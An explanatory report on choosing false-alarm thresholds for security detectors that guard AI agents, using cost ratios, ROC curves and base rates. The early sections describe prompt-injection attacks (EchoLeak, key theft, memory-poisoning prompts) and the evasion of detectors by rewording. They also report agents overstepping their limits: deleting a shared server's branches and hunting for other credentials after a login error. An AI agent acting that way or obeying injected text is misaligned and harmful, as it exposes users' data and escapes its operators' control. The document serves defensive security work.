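# Setting false-alarm tolerance by threat class in security detectors for AI agents

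## What does a security detector for AI agents decide, and how can it be wrong?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, define it as a system with an LLM at its core that plans, uses tools, acts in an outside environment and adjusts to the results. A chatbot answers in one pass, whereas an agent asked to fix a bug may open a dozen files, run the tests, search the web for an error message, edit the code and run the tests again before anyone checks its work.

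Each of those steps is a tool call, an action the agent takes through software, such as running a command, fetching a page or sending an email. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, the surrounding program runs the tool, and the result is added to the text the model reads before it chooses again. Agents differ in how many of these calls a person approves before they run. Shahriar and colleagues use a scale from level 0, where the system only makes recommendations, to level 3, where it plans and acts from end to end with little or no human involvement. The fewer calls a person reviews, the more security depends on automatic checks. A security detector is an automatic check that uses a classifier, rule or model to score what an agent reads or does and flag what looks dangerous.

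Much of the danger comes from prompt injection, which hides instructions in content an agent reads to turn it from its user's task. Conventional software keeps commands and data apart, but a language model takes in both as one stream of text (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*), and it may follow a sentence because it sounds like an order, whoever wrote it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack named EchoLeak, in which an agent's retrieval system picked up a malicious document from a company email and sensitive data went to the attacker's server without any action by the user. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security) reports that the injections Google found on live web pages included trivial pranks ("Tweet like a bird") as well as attempts to steal API keys,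 the passwords that programs use with one another, and to delete every file on the user's machine.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. In one, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a delete command against the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Anthropic sorts the causes of dangerous actions into overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a model that pursues its own goals, and notes that blocking the action is the defence in every case.

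### Where a detector can sit

A detector can screen what the agent reads (web pages, files, emails and the results of tool calls) before any of it reaches the model. Some screens check for wording typical of attacks. Others, Kim and colleagues note, check only where the content comes from, for instance by letting through addresses on an approved list. Screening at this point can stop an injection before it has any effect, but it does little against overreach, where the text is harmless and the problem is what the agent does next. Hostile text also doesn't always lead to harm, because an agent may recognise an injection and handle it correctly. For this reason, *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for agents, has the model report separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the behaviour is unsafe.

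A gate examines each tool call before it runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, includes tests that a gate can apply, such as whether the agent has authority to use the tool, whether the user's intent supports the call and whether sensitive fields come from trusted sources. The gate is the last chance to prevent a leak or an irreversible deletion, but it slows the agent down, since a long task contains many calls. *MAS-Guard* (2026) reduces the delay by running only the specialist checks that apply to the event, and running them in parallel. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) moves the check to just before the agent's reply reaches the user, so that it does not slow down every call. The detector can then examine the tool calls and their results, but it cannot stop an email that the agent has already sent.

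Review can also happen after the session ends. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that collects logs from coding agents on employees' laptops every hour and processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Reviewing the full log can reveal a problem that checking each call alone might miss. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a ticket, and the agent might read SSH keys (credentials for logging in to servers) and then make a web request.

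Session review is slow. Uber's system found hundreds of credentials that had leaked outside the company network, often too late to undo the exposure. The company then added a simple pattern-matching filter that blocks prompts containing secrets before they reach the coding agent. Of 212 credentials the filter flagged, 206 were real.

### What a flag sets off

A flag by itself changes nothing. Its effect depends on the response that the developers have attached to it.

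The mildest response is a warning. Anthropic's screen for tool results adds a note to the agent's context that the content looks suspect, and the agent carries on. A gate can instead refuse the call and let the agent retry. Claude Code's gate returns the reason with the refusal so that the agent can look for a safer route. Some coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Codex according to Kim and colleagues, ask the user for approval before they write a file or run a command. A plain block, like Uber's filter, stops the item and leaves the user to decide what to do next. The most severe response is to halt the agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon's cloud division, which recommends circuit breakers that suspend an agent without waiting for a human to confirm.

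How much harm a mistake does depends largely on the detector's response. A mistaken warning adds a sentence to the agent's context, while halting the agent by mistake can throw away an hour of work.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most detectors give each item a score, flag it if the score is at or above a threshold, and let it pass otherwise. ALRPHFS, a research system that Li and colleagues tested against their own, uses two thresholds. It compares an agent's behaviour with 301 stored attack patterns and treats a similarity of 0.8 or more as harmful and 0.5 or less as benign. It escalates anything in between, which means sending it to a slower and more capable model.

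Li and colleagues ran ALRPHFS on ADR-Bench, their own set of 302 agent tasks, of which 42 are harmful. They report how many harmful tasks it flagged and how many harmless tasks it flagged by mistake. Subtracting these counts from the 42 harmful and 260 harmless tasks gives the number of harmful tasks it missed and the number of harmless tasks it correctly left unflagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
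|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| Benign tasks | 34 | 226 | 260 |
| Total | 51 | 251 | 302 |

Four rates come out of this table.

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the detector flags: 34 of 260, or 13%.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that it does not flag: 25 of 42, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 17 of 51, or a third.
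- The base rate is the share of all screened items that are harmful: 42 of 302, or 14%.

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a benign item and misses an attack when it fails to flag a harmful one. Missed attacks include unflagged overreach, even though overreach involves no attacker. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here. ALRPHFS gets 243 of 302 tasks right, about 80%, while a detector that never flagged anything would catch no attacks but get 260 right, or 86%.

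The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign items that a detector flags, is easy to confuse with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A detector with a very low FPR can still be wrong in most of its flags if harmful items are rare enough.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Write s for an item's score and t for the threshold. Then FPR(t) is the probability that s ≥ t for a benign item, and FNR(t) is the probability that s < t for a harmful one. Lowering t can raise the FPR and lower the FNR, but never the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of harmful items caught (1 − FNR, also called recall) against the FPR for every possible threshold. The curve runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, and it climbs more steeply at the start for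 a better detector. Each point on the curve is an operating point, a pair of error rates that some threshold would produce.

People often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one (ties count half). The area measures how well the detector ranks items, but it doesn't show where to put the threshold, and Akinrele and Gowda warn that it can make a detector look better than it is. A security team that can tolerate an FPR of at most 1% will use only the leftmost hundredth of the plot, while the area averages over all of it. Two detectors with equal areas can perform very differently in that range.

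A better detector offers a better trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, but someone still has to choose where to set it. Uber's system runs a quick triage on each session and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower reasoning model. It caught 67% of the attacks on ADR-Bench and raised no false alarms. When Li and colleagues removed the triage step and sent every session to the reasoning model, it caught about 80%, but raised two false alarms and cost 29% more per task. They conclude that there is no universal operating point, and for deployment they chose a setting that favours precision.

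Zero false alarms in 260 benign tasks is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-positive rate of slightly over 1%. At that rate, 10,000 benign items would produce more than a hundred false alarms. Another reason for caution is that Uber's own team built the benchmark on which its system beat its rivals.

### Where the errors come from

Some false alarms occur because a detector has learnt to associate words like "ignore" or "system" with attacks, so a benign request that contains them can set it off. Google's researchers had a similar problem when they scanned web pages for injections. Many of the hits were research papers and security articles that quoted injections word for word to explain them.

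In other cases, it is unclear what counts as harmful. Analysts at Uber classed 34% of the alerts that reached them as true positives and 49% as false positives. In the remaining 17%, the detector had correctly spotted an attack, but the attacker was mostly Uber's own security staff testing the defences. Counting those alerts as true positives raises precision from 34% to 51%. Kim and colleagues say that blurred boundaries between secure and insecure content cause more false positives than detectors' limited accuracy does. That seems plausible for injected text but less so for credential strings, where the 97% precision of Uber's pattern filter suggests that the boundary is fairly sharp.

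Missed attacks, unlike most false alarms, can result from someone deliberately evading the detector. Attackers can reword an injection until it passes, and Kim and colleagues report that such adaptive attacks often get past model-based detectors. An FNR measured on last year's attacks may therefore underestimate the rate for this year's. Overreach involves no such opponent, but it is hard to catch because it often looks like ordinary problem-solving.

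### Two classes, one detector

A hypothetical company illustrates the choice of threshold. Its agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, and a detector screens each call together with its result. The detector gives each call a separate score for each of two threat classes. A threat class is a group of harmful events similar enough in damage and reversibility to share one cost estimate.

Class A is data exfiltration, here the sending of secrets outside the company. It occurs in 1 call in 10,000, or about once a day, and each miss costs $50,000. Class B is injected text that puts an advert into the agent's reply. It occurs in 1 call in 100, or about a hundred times a day, and each miss costs $20. Class B is a low-cost noise class, which means that each event does little harm and the harm can be reversed. A false alarm in either class costs $5, roughly the cost of a short interruption. To keep the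 arithmetic simple, we assume that a correct flag prevents the whole loss and that every false alarm costs the same, however many occur in a day.

Both classes resemble real incidents. Uber's leaked credentials belong with class A. For class B, Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons that tell an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. It counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These prompts are more serious than class B, which covers one advert in one reply, because they target the assistant's memory, where one success could affect many later replies. The $20 figure may therefore be too low for them.

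With no detector, the company would lose an average of $50,000 a day to class A and $2,000 to class B. One miss costs as much as 10,000 false alarms in class A but only four in class B, which is a reason to flag class A on much weaker evidence. But class A is a hundred times rarer, so at equal error rates a far larger share of its flags would be false. One argument for using a single threshold for both classes is that it would be easy to test and explain. Detectors also commonly ship with default settings, and Li and colleagues used the defaults when they ran one of their rival systems, Meta's LlamaFirewall.

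## How does the ratio of costs set the threshold?

A vendor's default threshold suits a company only if the company's costs happen to match it. A company can use decision theory to calculate a threshold from its own costs with a little arithmetic.

### From two costs to one threshold

Take a single tool call, and let p be the probability that it is harmful, given everything the detector can see. The detector either flags the call or lets it pass (sending it to a reviewer would be another option, and would change the sums). Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a missed attack. Flagging is a mistake only if the call is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the call pass is a mistake only if the call is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

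p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP.

Solving for p gives the threshold, p*:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

In the running example, p* is 5/50,005, or about 0.0001, for class A (exfiltration) and 5/25, or 0.2, for class B (adverts). The company should therefore stop a call that has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking a secret, but let through a call that has a 15% chance of carrying an advert. It can be right to stop a call even when it is almost certainly innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a familiar example of the same reasoning: a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

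The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by C_FP gives p* = 1/(1 + R), where R is the cost ratio, C_FN/C_FP. The company has to judge that a leak is as bad as 10,000 interruptions, but it doesn't have to put a price on either.

The cost ratio, R, is also the number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one more attack. Calls exactly at the threshold have 1 to R odds of being harmful, so flagging them produces R false alarms for each attack caught, or 10,000 for class A and four for class B. Calls with higher scores are more likely to be harmful, so the average number of false alarms per attack across all flagged calls is lower, often much lower.

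In class A, one call in 10,000 leaks a secret, so the average call's probability of leaking one is almost exactly the threshold. Flagging every call would cost 9,999 × $5 = $49,995 a day in false alarms, while flagging none would cost $50,000 a day in leaks. A detector for class A therefore mainly identifies calls that are safe enough to let through. For class B, flagging every call would cost $49,500 a day to prevent $2,000 of harm.

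### The loss that a flag averts

The simple formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan's general form drops this assumption and uses four costs. In his notation c10 is the cost of flagging a benign item, c00 of passing a benign one, c01 of passing a harmful one and c11 of flagging a harmful one. The threshold is

p* = (c10 − c00) / (c10 − c00 + c01 − c11).

For the two formulas to agree, C_FN in the simple one has to be c01 − c11, the loss that a flag would avert. This can be far smaller than the whole loss from the attack. Suppose the company has no gate and only reviews logs after the session, as Uber's system does. By then the secret has leaked, but a flag might still save a tenth of the $50,000 because someone can revoke the key. C_FN is then $5,000, so the later response raises p* from 0.0001 to 0.001, even though the attack and the detector are unchanged.

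Correct flags can also have a cost. If stopping an advert causes the same $5 interruption as a false alarm, a correct flag in class B saves a net $15 instead of $20, and p* rises from 0.2 to 0.25. The same correction makes no visible difference to the threshold for class A.

Elkan adds two "reasonableness" conditions, which require each mistake to cost more than the corresponding correct decision. If a flag averts no harm (c11 is at least c01) and false alarms still cost something, the best policy is never to flag. A security team could create this situation without noticing, for example by adding a warning for a class of harm that is complete before anyone reads the warning.

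Measuring costs from different starting points is another mistake. Elkan's example is a widely used dataset of German loan applicants. In its cost table, lending to a defaulter costs 5, refusing a good customer costs 1, and either correct decision costs nothing. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both entries for refusal should be equal. The table includes the profit lost by refusing a good customer, but not the profit gained by accepting one. For an agent, the equivalent mistake would be to count the $5 value of the blocked work as a cost of each false alarm and also count $5 as a gain from each harmless call that passes. This counts the same $5 twice, and it would raise the class B threshold from 0.2 to a third. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the situation just before the decision.

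Costs can also differ between items in the same class. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, and refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it wasn't. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%. Using one cost estimate for a whole threat class is a simplification, and a poor one if the class includes both a test password and the key to the production database.

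### When scores are not probabilities

Comparing a score with p* makes sense only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it outputs match how often attacks occur at those scores. Many detectors rank items well but output the wrong probabilities. Akinrele and Gowda cite evidence that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, though simple corrections after training help a good deal. Class A needs accurate calibration at very low probabilities, because the detector has to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. Even a rough check would take a lot of data, because 100,000 calls with a true attack probability of 0.0001 contain only about ten attacks.

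The ROC curve avoids the problem, since it depends only on how the detector ranks items. Write π for the base rate. At threshold t, the expected cost per screened call is

(1 − π) × FPR(t) × C_FP + π × FNR(t) × C_FN.

Lowering the threshold a little pays for itself if the extra attacks caught are worth more than the extra false alarms, and this holds as long as

(rise in recall) / (rise in FPR) > ((1 − π)/π) × (C_FP/C_FN).

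The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. The curve is steep at first and then flattens, so the company should keep lowering the threshold until the slope has fallen to the value on the right. Provost and Fawcett give a geometric version in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. All points on a line with this slope have the same expected cost, and lines closer to the top left of the plot have a lower expected cost. The best operating point is therefore where the curve meets the highest of these lines that it reaches.

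The slope is 9,999/10,000, or about 1, for class A and 99/4, or about 25, for class B. To see how the slope affects the error rates, suppose the company's detector has the same ROC curve for both classes, with recall equal to FPR to the power of 0.2. This curve is invented, but its shape is plausible. The detector would catch 40% of attacks at an FPR of 1% and 63% at an FPR of 10%. The table gives the cost of several settings, rounded to the nearest $10.

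| Setting | FPR | Attacks caught | Daily cost, class A | Daily cost, class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Best for class B | 0.24% | 30% | $35,130 | $1,520 |
| FPR fixed at 1% | 1% | 40% | $30,590 | $1,700 |
| Best for class A | 13.4% | 67% | $23,250 | $7,280 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | $50,000 | $49,500 |

The best false-positive rate for exfiltration is about 55 times the best rate for adverts, even though exfiltration is a hundred times rarer. Using the exfiltration setting for adverts would cost the company more than having no advert detector.

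At its best setting, the class A detector raises about 1,340 false alarms a day and catches two attacks every three days, an average of about 2,000 false alarms per attack caught. The marginal rate is higher, at close to 10,000 false alarms for each of the last few attacks caught. Nearly all the detector's flags are wrong, but this setting still has the lowest total cost, provided that the 1,340th interruption of the day costs no more than the first.

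The p* form of the rule is more convenient when the detector's scores are calibrated, because it applies to one call at a time and the probability already accounts for the base rate. With uncalibrated scores, the team needs the ROC form, which requires a separate estimate of the base rate and a labelled sample of attacks and benign calls to draw the curve.

Some detectors give probabilities that are right for the training data, where attacks might make up half of the examples, but wrong for real traffic. Elkan derives a correction that assumes the mix of attacks and benign items has changed, while attacks and benign items each look the same as before. With half-and-half training data, the correction multiplies the odds by π/(1 − π). A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in training. In class B the true odds are 9 to 99, a probability of 0.08, and the company should let the call pass. In class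 A the true odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.0009, and the company should flag the call.

### Costs in intrusion detection

People who built detectors for computer networks worked through the same problem about 25 years ago. Stolfo, Fan and colleagues came to it from work on bank fraud, where they found that accuracy and ROC analysis were misleading guides to how much money a detector saves (*Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*). Gaffney and Ulvila combined the ROC curve with the costs in a 2001 paper. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) restates the result and extends it to pairs of detectors.

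They measure everything in units of one false alarm. In this report's symbols, with R for the cost ratio, the expected cost per session is

min{R × FNR × π, (1 − FPR)(1 − π)} + min{R × (1 − FNR) × π, FPR × (1 − π)}.

The first bracket covers sessions without an alarm, and the second covers sessions with one. In both cases the administrator can respond or do nothing, and each "min" picks the action with the lower cost. The formula therefore allows for a case that the simple rule leaves out, in which the detector is so poor, or attacks so rare, that it is sensible to ignore an alarm.

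Ulvila and Gaffney's worked example uses data from a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which simulated the network of an air force base. The data had 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 sessions in one day. They assume a cost ratio of 500 and a detector with five possible settings. The best setting has an FPR of 0.015% and catches 72% of intrusions, at an expected cost per session equal to 0.009 false alarms. Over the whole day, it produces about 100 false alarms and misses 12 intrusions, for a total cost equal to roughly 6,100 false alarms. With no detector, the cost would be 21,500. They also calculate that the detector is useful only if the share of sessions that are intrusions is between about 7 in 100 million and about 7 in 1,000. Below that range, the administrator should ignore every alarm, and above it, the administrator should treat every session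 as an intrusion.

The cost ratio of 500 is an assumption, but the best setting depends little on it. With that detector and that base rate, the same setting is best for any cost ratio between about 40 and about 55,000, because the only more sensitive option is to flag everything. Many real detectors also have only a few usable settings, so a rough estimate of the cost ratio may be enough to choose among them.

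Ulvila and Gaffney conclude that nobody should judge a detector by the area under its ROC curve or by its false alarm rate alone, because neither measure includes the costs or the base rate. They also find two detectors are usually better than one, even if one of them is worse at every setting. In the DARPA example, responding to an alarm from either of two equally good detectors cuts the expected cost to less than a third. At much lower base rates, responding only when both raise an alarm is best. These figures assume that the two detectors' errors are independent, which is doubtful for prompt injection because a message reworded to get past one language model may well get past another.

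Ulvila and Gaffney use one cost ratio for all intrusions. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) gives each category of attack its own costs. It separates damage cost (the harm an attack does if nobody stops it), response cost (what it takes to act on an alarm) and operational cost (the computing needed to run the detector). The researchers assigned the first two themselves, in relative points.

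| Category of attack | Damage cost | Response cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains full control of a machine | 100 | 40–60 |
| Outsider gains an ordinary user's access | 50 | 20–40 |
| Denial of service | 30 | 10–15 |
| Probing the network for information | 2 | 5–7 |

Under one rule, the system responds only when the damage cost exceeds the response cost. The damage cost of probing does not exceed the response cost, so the system only logs probes. The cost of a false alarm is the response cost plus a penalty for disrupting legitimate work.

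Lee and colleagues tested the rule on the DARPA data. The total cost would have been 38,256 points with no detector and 24,046 with a perfect detector that followed the rule. Their models' total costs ranged from 24,646 to 25,776 with the rule, and from 27,105 to 28,255 when they responded to every intrusion they detected. The most accurate model, with an error rate of 0.085%, had a slightly higher total cost than one with an error rate of 0.122%. Lee and colleagues also cut operational cost by 57% to 79% by first trying rules that needed little computation, and computing features that needed more only when those rules weren't precise enough.

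The rule treats the detector's verdict as certain, but Elkan's formula allows for error. Using the same points, if a response has a cost of 60 whether or not the alarm is right, and an unanswered takeover has a cost of 100, responding is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack is above 0.6. That threshold seems much too high for the most serious category in the table, probably because of the scale. Lee and colleagues warn that damage and response may have no common unit, and that attempts to put every factor in dollars usually give misleading results. Relative points are good enough to rank the categories and to show that probes aren't worth responding to, but setting a threshold requires measuring damage and false alarms on the same scale.

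### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

A common alternative doesn't use costs. The team sets the highest FPR it will tolerate, often 1%, and chooses the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which comes from hypothesis testing, where a researcher caps the chance of a false positive and then looks for the most powerful test. According to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021), it was not applied to classification until the 2000s.

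A cap on the false-alarm rate is useful when costs are hard to measure. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of disease screening, where a false positive causes anxiety, a false negative can cause pain, and nobody has a good way to weigh one against the other. A company may be equally unable to put a value on its customers' trust. A cap is also easy to state and audit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) points out that cost-sensitive methods put no guaranteed limit on either kind of error. A team that minimises expected cost could therefore end up with more false alarms than its staff can handle. With a 1% cap, 10,000 calls a day would produce at most about 100 false alarms.

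Even so, a cap doesn't remove the cost judgement. The Neyman–Pearson threshold and the minimum-cost threshold are both points on the same ROC curve. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found the same thing in practice: adjusting the costs, moving the threshold and resampling the training data all produced classifiers on one curve. Every point on the curve has a slope, so the slope formula can run backwards:

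implied C_FN/C_FP = ((1 − π)/π) / (slope at the chosen point).

At an FPR of 1%, the invented curve used above has a slope of about 8, which implies a cost ratio of about 1,260 for class A and 12 for class B. If each false alarm costs $5, a company that sets a 1% cap for both classes is acting as if a leaked secret cost about $6,300 and an advert about $62. Its own estimates are $50,000 and $20, so the cap is too strict for exfiltration, at an extra cost of $7,340 a day, and too loose for adverts, at an extra cost of $180 a day.

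A team can also cap the miss rate and minimise false alarms within that cap. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) sets the problem up this way for cases where a miss is the graver error. Such a cap can be expensive even for exfiltration, which seems to be one of those cases. On the same curve, requiring the detector to catch 95% of leaks would mean flagging 77% of benign calls. The total cost would be about $41,190 a day, against $23,250 at the lowest-cost setting. Choosing the 95% rule would imply that a leak costs just over $200,000.

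The calculation tolerates large errors in the cost estimates, so uncertain estimates can still be useful. If the company set its threshold using a class A cost ratio that was too low by a factor of three, its daily cost would be 13% above the minimum, compared with 32% for the 1% cap. An estimate to within an order of magnitude is often enough, and most security teams could say whether a leaked production key is worth ten, a thousand or a hundred thousand interruptions. The cap makes more sense when the real limit is capacity, such as the number of alerts that staff can read. Even then, working out the cost ratio that the cap implies takes a minute and may show that the cap is unreasonable.

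A detector can also meet its FPR cap in testing but exceed it in use. If a team tests its detector on 1,000 benign calls and picks the threshold that flags exactly ten of them, there is a nearly even chance that the true FPR is above 1%. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) sets the threshold from the ranked scores of benign items, with enough margin to keep the true rate under the cap with high probability. The strictest version puts the threshold above every benign score in the sample. For 95% confidence in a 1% cap, that requires at least 299 benign items, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The margin causes the detector to miss a few more attacks.

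In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) test a prompt-injection detector that compares a suspect text with a clean version of it and measures how much the meaning has changed. They set the threshold with a 3% cap on false positives and ran the detector with four different language models. They report false-positive rates from 1.7% to 5.5%. The average, 2.93%, meets the cap, but a company would deploy only one of the four models, and that model's rate could exceed 3%. Their precision and recall figures, on a test set split almost equally between clean and injected texts, imply somewhat different false-positive rates, with three of the four models above 3%.

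### The cost ratio inside accuracy and F1

Teams that never discuss costs often choose the threshold that optimizes some summary score. This choice also implies a cost ratio, usually one that nobody would defend.

Accuracy weights every mistake equally, so its cost ratio is 1 and its threshold is 0.5, as Elkan notes for standard learning algorithms. On real traffic, this would treat a leaked secret as equal in harm to one interruption from a false alarm.

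On a balanced test set, where half the items are attacks, the most accurate setting is the point where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. In deployment, that slope implies a cost ratio of (1 − π)/π, which is 9,999 for class A and 99 for class B. This is almost exactly right for exfiltration, but only because of the numbers in the example, and it is 25 times too high for adverts. Sekar and colleagues' threshold also depends on the balance of the test set because their procedure aims to flag about half of all items, which is reasonable when half are injections but unworkable when only 1% are.

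F1 is the usual replacement for accuracy when attacks are rare. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. False alarms and misses carry the same weight in the denominator, which suggests a cost ratio of 1 again, but the real answer is stranger. Flagging one more item with probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the top of the fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom (since 2TP + FP + FN equals the number of flags plus the number of attacks). This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half of the best F1 that the detector can reach.

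The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1, so the implied ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm depends on how good the detector is. If the best F1 is 0.9, the threshold is 0.45 and the cost ratio is 1.2. If the best F1 is 0.1, the threshold is 0.05 and the cost ratio is 19. Improving the detector would thus lower the implied relative cost of a missed attack, though the damage from an attack doesn't depend on the detector's quality. And since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5, so F1 is unsuitable with any detector for a class where false alarms are worse than misses.

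A variant called F-beta lets the team weight recall against precision. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses it to set the threshold of a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training, with a beta of 0.2 to emphasise precision and avoid refusing harmless requests. For one of the models tested, the resulting threshold is 0.88. If the detector's scores were calibrated, this would imply a cost ratio of about 0.14, meaning that one false alarm is as bad as about seven missed jailbreaks. That may be a fair judgement for a chatbot whose users mostly ask harmless questions. Using the same threshold for class A would mean valuing a leaked secret at a loss of about 70 cents.

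## How does the rarity of attacks change how many false alarms are worth accepting?

The threshold p* depends only on costs. A call with a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking a secret is worth stopping whether leaks happen every day or once a year. But when leaks are rarer, it takes stronger evidence to raise a call's probability of leaking a secret to 1 in 5,000, and a larger share of the detector's flags are wrong at any given FPR.

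### Why most alarms are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's usefulness. The base-rate fallacy is interpreting a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

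The same reasoning gives a detector's precision:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

The top is the share of all items that are harmful and flagged, and the bottom is the share that are flagged at all. In terms of odds, the formula is

odds that a flag is correct = π/(1 − π) × recall/FPR.

Precision depends on how common attacks are in the traffic and on the ratio of the detector's recall to its false-positive rate (FPR). If attacks become ten times rarer and recall stays the same, the FPR has to fall about tenfold to keep precision where it was.

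The journal version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applies this to a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70%, precision would still be 58%, but if it caught them all with an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2%. The FPR therefore matters much more than recall here. Several detectors whose published results Axelsson examined had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this office.

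The table shows daily counts for the running example on the invented ROC curve, first with a 1% FPR for both classes and then with the lowest-cost setting for each.

| Class and setting | FPR | False alarms a day | Attacks caught a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exfiltration), 1% cap | 1% | 100 | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| B (adverts), 1% cap | 1% | 99 | 40 | 29% |
| A, lowest cost | 13.4% | 1,340 | 0.67 | 0.05% |
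| B, lowest cost | 0.24% | 24 | 30 | 56% |

Axelsson would probably reject the third row. He assumed a single security officer reads the alarms, and he cites studies of operators in power stations and paper mills which suggest people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. But a precision requirement can be expensive. If the company insisted that half of its class A flags be correct, it would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 and would catch 10% of leaks. The total cost would be about $45,000 a day, compared with $23,250 at the lowest-cost setting.

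The two positions differ over what a false alarm costs. The $5 figure is plausible if the agent responds to a flag by trying a safer route on its own, but much less plausible if a person has to read 1,340 alarms a day and still notice the real one.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem. Acting on every signal is costly when few users are attackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting could help by allowing time for a second signal. At the 1% cap, one class A flag has a 0.4% chance of being right, while two independent flags on the same call would have a 14% chance. But two flags triggered by the same suspicious sentence aren't independent, and a leak may be complete before the second flag arrives.

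### Precision at realistic base rates

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None varied that proportion.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated how precision changes as the share of attacks falls. They tested seven prompt-injection detectors: three they had trained themselves, two injection detectors released by others, and two general safety classifiers. The most accurate was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, with an F1 of 0.988 on a test set that was 53% attacks. The table gives the precision of this detector and of another fine-tuned model, DistilBERT, at thresholds chosen on separate validation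 data.

| Benign items to attacks | 90:10 | 99:1 | 999:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.893 | 0.431 | 0.070 |
| DistilBERT | 0.813 | 0.284 | 0.038 |

Only the traffic differs between columns; the detectors are the same, and DeBERTa's recall is always about 75 times its FPR. At the class A base rate of 1 in 10,000, its precision would be about 0.7%. It would still be worth using against exfiltration, because the company would spend about $670 on roughly 130 false alarms for each $50,000 leak it stopped. At a 999:1 ratio of benign to attack traffic, the detector raises 13 false alarms for each attack it catches, and it would cost more than it saved if each attack did only $20 of harm.

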